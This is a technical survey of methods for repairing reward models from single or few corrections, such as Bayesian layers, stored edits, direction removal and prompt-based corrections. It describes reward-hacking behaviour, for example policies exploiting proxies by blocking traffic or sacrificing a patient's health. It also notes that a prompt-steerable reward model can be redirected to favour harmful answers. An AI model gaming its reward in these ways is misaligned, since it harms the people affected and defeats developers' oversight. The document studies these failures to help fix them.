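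| Task | What the proxy rewards | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | Standing at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | High average speed | Blocking the slip road so that other cars cannot join | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Low treatment costs | Sacrificing the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic policy | Health and economic outcomes, without the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |

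After two rounds, Preference-Based Reward Repair did substantially better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on the traffic task. The comparisons came from a simulated judge with access to the true reward, so they leave out most of the ways real people are inconsistent. Each round is also much larger than a single correction, although the smallest rounds compare only 38 trajectories, 19 from each policy.

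The choice of comparisons was as important as the loss. A rival method also learned an added correction, but it took pairs from its current policy and selected them based on how uncertain the model was about them. In the garden, that policy always went to the sprinkler. The judge preferred trips that passed more tomatoes, so the method raised the reward for the tomatoes along that route and never explored the rest. As in the "Humans" game, data from the exploiting policy contained too little about other behaviour.

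Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that a single comparison can be enough. In their example, the policy chooses once from $n$ options. The proxy ranks a bad option first and the best option second, while the reference policy picks an option that is better than the bad one. One comparison lowers the bad option in the proxy's ranking, and the policy then switches to the best option. Finding a useful comparison by choosing pairs at random would take $n/2$ attempts on average.

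In a second example, the proxy's next choice is better than the reference policy's option but not the best available. Further comparisons then match the proxy's ranking, so the loss discourages any more changes, and the policy never reaches the best option. This is consistent with the method's guarantee that the policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. The guarantee assumes noise-free judgments of a particular kind and comparisons of all the relevant trajectories.

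### Training a new policy from scratch

A reward can also seem repaired only because the current policy no longer visits the states where the reward is wrong. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by freezing a learned reward and training a new, randomly initialised policy on it. A failure at this stage is called a relearning failure.

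In one test with a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of data collection, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps of training, most comparisons involved good running, and few showed how a robot gets from poor movement to good. They suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to policies that were just starting to learn.

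A second environment had two rooms, with a reward for staying in one. The original policy rarely visited the other room, where the reward network sometimes gave wrongly high scores. Some new policies went there and earned almost nothing under the true reward. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures, because the networks' false peaks partly cancelled out. Both environments were simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies might not work at larger scale.

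Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran a similar test on their repaired rewards. New policies trained with different random seeds still performed well. Training for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance on insulin dosing eventually got worse. They sensibly recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as during the repair, but this means the repaired insulin reward remains reliable only under limited optimisation.

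### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

Removing one error can also make the policy rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this with a common flaw of reward models, a preference for long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on a reward model's score minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$.

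| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have judged the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models score the resulting answers as more confident. But shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, so some of the lost accuracy may have come directly from the shorter length.

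They also prove that scores on a fixed test set, even one that uses the true reward, cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem or goes too far. Their proof keeps the reward model, correction and test set the same and changes only the policy that training starts from. Suppose the robot's test set contains the stationary pose, its neighbours and the stride. A reward model with the crouch error passes this test whatever the policy does, but the error causes trouble only if the policy finds the crouch during training.

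To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to check how policies behave after optimising the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. For twelve of the methods, the published results showed that the trained policy had improved but didn't cover what happened to other biases.

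They also re-evaluated a published calibration method on five reward models. Across a whole benchmark, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before calibration. The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters for optimisation, because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt.

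A length penalty changes the score of every answer, so it is much broader than one relabelled case. But a single correction to a neural network can also reward or penalise accidental features, such as length if the chosen answer happens to be longer. It is therefore sensible to run the same test after retraining for small corrections too.

### Would a Gaussian process fare better?

With a squared-exponential kernel and a low prior mean, a Gaussian process gives low scores to states far from all its labels, which is an advantage over the networks that produced false peaks in the two-room test. It can still score some states higher than any of its labels, as it did for the vase near the table's edge.

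The "Humans" game shows how a Gaussian process might handle the missing concept. Describe each frame by three numbers: $x_1$ is 1 if a human escapes and 0 otherwise, $x_2$ is the amount of new yellow in the score bar, and $x_3$ is 1 if the frowny face appears. A rescue adds 1 unit of yellow and the face adds 2. Suppose the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = x_1x_1' + 9\,x_2x_2' + 100\,x_3x_3'.$$

The reward here is a weighted sum of the three features, with a prior mean of zero. The larger coefficients let the conspicuous features have larger weights. The table shows the exact scores without label noise. In every column, the model has already learned that an ordinary rescue scores 1.

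| Frame | No correction | Explosion labelled 0 | Rescue with frozen bar labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rescue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explosion with frowny face | 1.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bar grows, nobody saved | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Rescue with frozen bar | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

This invented model reproduces the pattern in the reader's rerun. The negative label has a gain of 1, but its spread to the bar-only frame is 0.02, because the model attributes the low score to the face. The single counterfactual label corrects all four scores, because the model then attributes the full reward to the escape alone and gives the bar no credit for the ordinary rescue. Both models therefore need the same informative example.

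The Gaussian process makes it easier to find that example. Before any correction, its standard deviation is zero for an ordinary rescue but 0.95 for both doctored frames, so a developer can see that the model has not separated the escape from the bar. Someone would still have to think of those frames and create them, since they never occur in play. This works only because the inputs include a feature for the escape.

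### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers can also use the uncertainty directly, by lowering the reward wherever the model is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one such rule. They replace each reward with its value under a pessimistic distribution, with a cost for departing from what the model believes. The resulting cautious reward is

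$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\ln \mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

and if the model's belief about $r$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ means more caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the ordinary mean reward, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest reward possible under the model. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight on a standard penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

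In the robot example, suppose someone has labelled the stride once but nobody has labelled the crouch. There is also a faster stride that nobody has labelled. With $\beta = 1$, the scores after the first correction are:

| Behaviour | Correct score | Mean | Variance | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper stride | +1.0 | +0.80 | 0.09 | +0.75 |
| Crouch | −1.0 | +0.90 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Faster stride | +1.2 | +0.90 | 1.00 | +0.40 |

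The cautious policy walks after a single correction, whereas the ordinary one needed two. This is the best argument for Gaussian processes on this point, because caution protects against errors that the correction never reached. But caution also makes the policy avoid the faster stride, which has exactly the same mean and variance as the crouch. The protection disappears if $\beta$ is above about 4.5, because the crouch then scores higher than the slower stride again.

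Neural networks can use the same rule if they provide a variance. Hahami and colleagues point to methods that put a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights. This is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on the hidden representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty for rewards that depend on feature directions with high uncertainty under the training data.

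Another option is to train several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares using the mean of their scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Armstrong's rule of taking the lower of two rewards is the lowest-score method with only two rewards. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real exploits. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proved that many methods penalising distance from a starting policy are also vulnerable to reward hacking.

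Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that agreement can be misleading. With five equally accurate models, for example, raising the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the error variance of their average from 60% to 92% of a single model's. Their expected disagreement falls from 40% to 8% of that same single-model variance, so the ensemble looks more reliable even though its average is less accurate. They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the models' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions.

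The penalty also depends on whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) notes that its uncertainty penalty is a valid lower bound only with a separate calibration result, so using a Gaussian process is not enough by itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates a reward model's intervals on held-out data. Such calibration is least certain for answers unlike those in the training set, but it matters most there because the policy moves towards those answers.

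A Gaussian process can also make a wrong prediction with low variance when many of its labels contain the same mistake. Suppose ten people see the crouch in a still photograph, mistake it for part of a stride and label it +1. The posterior variance at the crouch falls to 0.01, so the penalty almost vanishes. The crouch then has a cautious score of +0.99, well above the stride's, and the policy crouches again.

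## Can large reward models be built to take single corrections?

A large reward model computes a hidden representation that already groups many answers by meaning, and developers can use it to spread a single correction. They can put a Bayesian model on top of the representation, store the correction and look it up when a similar case appears, or remove a misleading direction from the representation. If the reward model is a language model acting as a judge, they can also write the correction into its prompt.

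### A Bayesian output layer

An ordinary linear layer scores a hidden representation $h(x)$ as $r(x)=u\cdot h(x)$. A Bayesian layer replaces the single set of weights $u$ with a Gaussian distribution that has mean $u$ and covariance matrix $S$, while the rest of the network stays frozen. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this model to predict the rewards of nodes in a search. A label $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ changes the scores by

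$$r'(x)-r(x)=\frac{h(x)^\top S\,h(x_0)}{h(x_0)^\top S\,h(x_0)+\sigma^2}\,\big(y-r(x_0)\big).$$

This is the Gaussian process update with the kernel $h(x)^\top S\,h(x_0)$. Earlier labels shrink $S$ in the directions they cover, so a correction mostly changes the weights that are still uncertain.

That can prevent some accidental side effects. In the earlier example of the invented source, a gradient step rewarded length as well as honesty because the honest answer happened to be longer. Suppose many previous comparisons have settled how much length matters, so the length weight has a variance of 0.04, while the honesty weight still has a variance of 1. The table gives each answer's change in score divided by the rejected answer's change.

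| Answer | Gradient step | Bayesian layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer in other words | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Short answer on another topic with an invented source | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long answer with an invented source | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Long answer that needs no source | −0.50 | −0.02 |

The Bayesian layer now penalises the long answer with an invented source and barely changes the reward for the harmless long answer. If the earlier comparisons had been wrong about length, the correction would have done just as little to fix that mistake.

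The gain is a bigger problem. With $n$ numerical labels and a representation of $d$ numbers, the posterior variance averaged over the labelled cases is at most $d\sigma^2/n$, so the average gain from relabelling one of them is at most $d/n$. For 4,096 numbers and 100,000 labels, that is about 4%. To raise it to 90%, the developer would have to count the correction as roughly 220 ordinary labels. The gain is higher for an answer unlike anything in the training data, because the variance there is still large.

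The update itself takes little computation, since one label changes each entry of the matrix $S$ once, and $S$ has about 17 million entries when $d$ is 4,096. A nonlinear kernel, such as the squared exponential, needs much more. The computation for exact inference then grows with the cube of the number of labels, and for 200,000 labels the kernel matrix alone takes up 320 gigabytes at double precision. If the developer has already factorised the matrix, the computation for adding one label grows only with the square of the number of labels. Sparse approximations reduce the computation further by summarising the labels with a smaller set of representative points.

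*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model can need little compute on text. It put a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on frozen 384-number representations of mathematics problems, and set the length-scale from the median distance. The Gaussian process predicted how often a language model would solve each problem, which is similar to predicting a reward. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a moving average or a linear model, and the whole method added about 1% to training time.

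The method saves computation partly by keeping the updated mean after each batch but restoring the original covariance, so it only has to invert a matrix the size of one batch. As a result, the model's uncertainty doesn't shrink from batch to batch, and each new observation has a gain of 1. This suits a success rate that drifts during training. In a reward model, it would let a single new label override any number of earlier ones, whether the new label is a correction or a mistake.

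When the labels are comparisons, developers can apply the Laplace approximation to the final layer, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. If $d_i$ is the difference between the representations of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the person's choice, the covariance of the weights is the inverse of

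$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior. A comparison that the model finds evenly balanced contributes with a weight of 0.25, and one that it predicts with 98% confidence contributes with a weight of 0.02. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this method to an already trained reward model with about 512 parameters in its final layer, and uses the uncertainty to choose questions.

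### Reward models that track their own uncertainty

Most developers who want uncertainty estimates from a large reward model train an ensemble, according to the overview in *RewardUQ* (2026). Others use the Laplace approximation on the final layer or on a small adapter, or train the model to output a variance along with each score. This variance can reflect how much people disagree about an answer, but it does not determine how far a new label should move the score.

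In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) added 100 small networks to a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma. Each network combines a trainable part with a fixed random part, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. For every prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and the system requested a choice between the pair for which the small networks' predictions differed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy performed as well as one trained by a standard offline method on 200,000.

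The results from Asghari and colleagues show that the system uses labels efficiently, but they don't show that it can fix a score from a single correction. The choices came from a larger reward model simulating human judges and arrived in batches of 64. The study measured how often the final policy beat a baseline, not how any one choice changed the scores. Much of the improvement came from updating the policy and reward model together, even without the uncertainty estimates. The frequently quoted thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. The language model stayed frozen while the 100 small networks trained, but it changed whenever the main reward output trained, so the measure of similarity also shifted between batches.

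A Bayesian layer can also make reward hacking worse if the developer misuses its uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard Bayesian rule raises the scores of uncertain answers. The rule treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. For a Gaussian belief, this adds $\sigma^2/2\beta$ to the mean, the same amount that their cautious rule subtracts. With $\beta=1$, the score of the walking robot's unlabelled crouch would rise from 0.90 to 1.40, far above that of the proper stride.

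### Stored corrections

A developer can also leave every weight unchanged and store the correction separately. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential version for language models. When the model makes an error, GRACE stores the hidden representation of that input as a key. It then trains a replacement vector for 100 gradient steps to make the model give the right output. A later input receives the replacement if its representation lies within a set radius of the key. Any other input passes through the original network.

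The gain is close to 1 because the replacement vector is trained only on the correction. The radius acts as a length-scale with a sharp cutoff. If the replacement feeds directly into a reward model's output layer, the spread is 1 for cases inside the radius that had the same old score as the corrected case, and 0 for cases outside it.

If a new correction falls near an existing key and has the same label, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If the labels differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. The table applies this rule to the earlier example of the robot's stationary pose, labelled −1, and the start of a stride 10° away, labelled +1. The stored key starts with a radius of 12°, and the Gaussian process has the same 10° length-scale as in that example.

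| Knee angle relative to the pose | Stored key, pose corrected | Stored keys, stride labelled too | Gaussian process, pose corrected | Gaussian process, stride labelled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | −1 | +1 | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| 0° (pose) | −1 | −1 | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| +10° (start of stride) | −1 | +1 | −0.10 | +0.86 |
| +20° | +1 | +1 | +0.75 | +1.52 |

Both methods protect the stride, but GRACE shrinks the radius in every direction, so it also undoes the correction at −10°, where nobody objected to it. The Gaussian process instead lowers the score at −10° further.

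The GRACE experiments come closer to testing single corrections than most experiments do, because each edit used one real mistake and no paraphrases. After 1,000 edits, a small question-answering model scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on the original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same stream of mistakes scored 0.82 on the edited questions and 0.56 on the original test. GRACE needed only 137 keys for the 1,000 edits, so many keys covered several questions. A larger initial radius helped with rephrased questions but interfered more with unrelated ones. The choice of layer also mattered, and edits to one late layer with a small radius did not generalise at all.

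Later comparisons were less favourable to GRACE. In *MEMOIR* (2025), it kept perfect scores on the edits and on unrelated inputs, but its score on rephrased edits ranged from 0.46 down to 0.02. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also found that GRACE did poorly on paraphrases after 2,000 edits. A radius small enough to protect unrelated text apparently excludes many sentences with the same meaning as the edit.

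SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), replaces the radius with a learned scope classifier, which predicts whether a stored edit applies to a new input. If it does, a second model produces the answer. Developers train the classifier on pairs that show which inputs each edit should and should not affect. The classifier could therefore learn the intended scope of a correction, for example that a complaint about a vase also covers a neighbour's window. But developers need many of these pairs before the first correction arrives. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* reports that SERAC forgets earlier edits when many arrive in sequence.

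Newer methods still aim to combine the same properties. *HoReN* (2026) requires an edited model to give the new answer to the original prompt and a paraphrase of it, and the old answer to an unrelated question. It matches inputs to stored edits in a different way, because edits get harder to keep apart as they accumulate.

Published success rates for editing can be misleading. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and Tan (2025) tested single edits on real errors made by language models and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with nearly perfect results in earlier tests. Many earlier tests fed the model the correct preceding words while it answered, so one wrong word could not lead to others. A reward model outputs a single number, so it would avoid this particular problem.

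However, a policy trained against a reward model searches for the model's errors. If a correction has a radius of 12°, a pose 13° from the corrected one still scores +1, and the policy can move there. Malomgré and Simoens name GRACE as the closest precedent for their reward patches and identify this search as the main difference. They also note that an edit may add a requirement that conflicts with the original training data, in which case the old model was not wrong according to its training labels.

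### MemReward

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used stored examples to supply missing rewards while a language model trained on mathematics, questions and code. The examples consist of questions, the model's reasoning and its answers, with labels for whether the answers were right. The system links a new question to a fixed number of the most similar stored ones. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, then predicts whether each new answer is correct.

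The graph network uses a fixed number of neighbours instead of a radius. This works like a length-scale that grows where examples are sparse, so even a very unusual question gets a prediction based on the nearest examples. The network learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

With true labels for only 20% of the answers, MemReward reached 97.3% of the performance of full labelling on a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on those labelled answers alone reached 95.6%, so MemReward added 1.7 percentage points. The benefit was larger on a smaller model. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

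| Rewards for the unlabelled 80% | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained on the labelled 20% only) | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Majority vote of the nearest labelled questions | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True labels for all | 70.5 | 79.1 |

The labels spread usefully to new questions, but Luo and colleagues built the memory and trained the graph network before reinforcement learning began, and they did not measure the effect of adding one corrected label. In the simpler voting method, changing one label can reverse a prediction only where the other neighbours are almost evenly split.

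### Removing a direction

Some errors come from a feature that the model rewards everywhere, such as length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove such features from the hidden representation. They average the representations of answers with the feature, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. Each representation then becomes

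$$h'(x)=h(x)-\alpha\,\big(p\cdot h(x)\big)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit and a value of 1 removes the direction completely. The score changes by $-\alpha\,(u\cdot p)\,(p\cdot h(x))$, so the spread from $x_0$ to $x$ is $p\cdot h(x)/p\cdot h(x_0)$. It depends only on how strongly each answer shows the feature and does not fade with distance in other respects.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, finding the length direction by comparing short and long versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The results carried over to other data. In an older model that favoured long answers, the correlation between score and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models instead penalised long correct answers, probably because their developers had overcorrected. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics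 problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same method reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. Before the edit, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Results were mixed for position bias, which depends on where an answer appears in a list, with clear improvement in three of the five models. Removing all three biases together lowered average accuracy on the general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

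Full removal ($\alpha=1$) was sometimes too strong. For one model, it reduced the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13, while $\alpha=0.5$ left it at 0.35. The developer therefore needs test data to choose $\alpha$.

The method could not fix sycophancy, defined here as a preference for answers that agree with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the reward models still favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the agreement direction also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other harm. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also favour the writing styles of particular language models, and they consider this bias too entangled with content for a simple edit.

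*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of the output layer instead. At full strength, this edit is mathematically the same as removing a direction from the representation. That direction is the average difference in representation between answers that a reward model wrongly preferred and the better answers they were compared with. The wrongly preferred answers included legal answers with false authority or missing caveats. For each model, the edit targeted the three or four worst kinds of failure, with about 20 training pairs for each kind.

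Across eight reward models, the share of targeted pairs ranked correctly rose by 15 to 36 percentage points. In every model, the gain was larger than from fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general data. The side effects varied. In one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a difficult set of chat comparisons rose from 32% to 64%, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 36% to 29%.

The formula also works with a single pair. Suppose the reward model scores the worse answer two points higher. With $\alpha=1$ the two answers tie, and with $\alpha=1.25$ the better one leads by half a point. But for one pair, this edit moves the output weights in the same direction as a gradient step on that comparison, so it rewards the same accidental differences between the answers, such as length. Averaging over several pairs helps cancel these differences. Liu and colleagues also kept the better and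 worse answers in their legal pairs almost equally long.

*BiasReducer* (2026) learns a collection of such edits in advance and chooses which ones to apply to each new dataset. It improved average results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. It also reduced sycophancy in a policy trained on the edited reward, so the failure in *One Bias After Another* does not rule out every edit of this kind.

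### Corrections in the prompt

A language model that acts as a judge can read a written correction before it scores an answer. The person giving the correction can then state how broadly it applies, which a label alone does not show. For example, the owner of the broken vase could write that the robot must not damage anything that belongs to somebody. This does not change the model's weights, and deleting the text removes the correction.

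No formula gives the gain or the spread, since both depend on how the model interprets the text. Controlled comparisons suggest that a correction often spreads better from the prompt than through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compares what pretrained models could infer from the same information when it was given in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, which agrees with the earlier experiments by Matelsky and colleagues on single statements. Fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation, though, when it was part of a larger body of knowledge. Fine-tuning also improved when the training data included inferences that the model had made from the prompt.

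*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that fine-tuned models were better than prompted ones at recognising new examples of an artificial language defined by formal rules. Results from prompts also varied much more between models. It may therefore be better to put a correction about an answer's meaning in a prompt and to use training for precise patterns that need many examples.

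*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trained reward models to read example comparisons from the prompt and apply the standard those comparisons reflect to new answers. The weights stay fixed after training. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety, code and mathematics. For each test question, the example comparisons came from the same subject.

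| Comparisons in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% |
| 2 | 64.9% |
| 8 | 67.6% |
| 64 | 70.8% |
| Conventional reward model, none | 70.2% |

One comparison was not enough to match the conventional model. On chat questions, accuracy with one comparison averaged 48%, slightly worse than guessing, and varied widely depending on which comparison was used. Conventional reward models did not benefit from having the same examples in their prompts, so the specially trained model's ability to use them came from its training.

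The model also followed examples with reversed labels, even when they favoured harmful or dishonest answers. Its accuracy, measured against the reversed labels, reached 89%. The examples' influence spread widely, but this means that anyone who can alter the prompt can redirect the reward. Hong and colleagues also trained a policy using a reward model with eight mathematical comparisons in its prompt. The policy solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% for one trained with a conventional reward model.

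The reward model also outputs a confidence, but this does not reliably indicate where a correction applies. Under the training objective, the ideal confidence for each comparison depends on the number of examples in the prompt, not on their relevance.

A judge's interpretation also affects what the policy learns. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which language models learned to answer factual questions or decline. When a judge wrongly accepted one answer, the policy memorised it for that question alone. But when one judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, the policy declined 98% of new questions of that kind. If corrections work the same way, fixing the judge's verdict on one answer would repair little else, while changing how it judges a whole category could have a large effect.

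### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What sets the gain | What sets the spread | Cost of a correction | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian output layer | Remaining uncertainty and the weight given to the label | Representations, adjusted for earlier labels | Small for a linear layer, large for exact nonlinear inference | Rewards accidental differences that earlier labels have not tested |
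| Stored correction | Training on the correction alone | Radius, number of neighbours or scope classifier | One stored entry and a lookup for every score | Misses paraphrases, or affects unrelated cases if the scope is too wide |
| Edited direction | Strength of the edit | How strongly an answer shows the feature | A set of contrasting pairs, but no retraining | Can remove useful signals everywhere |
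| Prompt | The judge's interpretation | The judge's interpretation | A longer prompt for every score | Follows harmful corrections too |

Any of the first three approaches can produce a high gain fairly easily, by weighting the label, storing a replacement or strengthening the edit, but none of them reliably produces the right spread from one label. With a prompt, a person can describe the spread in words, but a judge may apply the description incorrectly, and a prompt with only one example gave poor results.

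None of these studies did all three of the following: add a single correction to a large reward model, measure its effect on both related and unrelated answers, and then retrain a policy. GRACE made edits one at a time, but not to a reward model. Malomgré and Simoens patched a reward that a policy was optimising, but over only three dimensions. Hong and colleagues tested a single comparison in the prompt, but trained their policy with eight. Preference-Based Reward Repair retrained the policy after each round of corrections, but each round used hundreds of comparisons.
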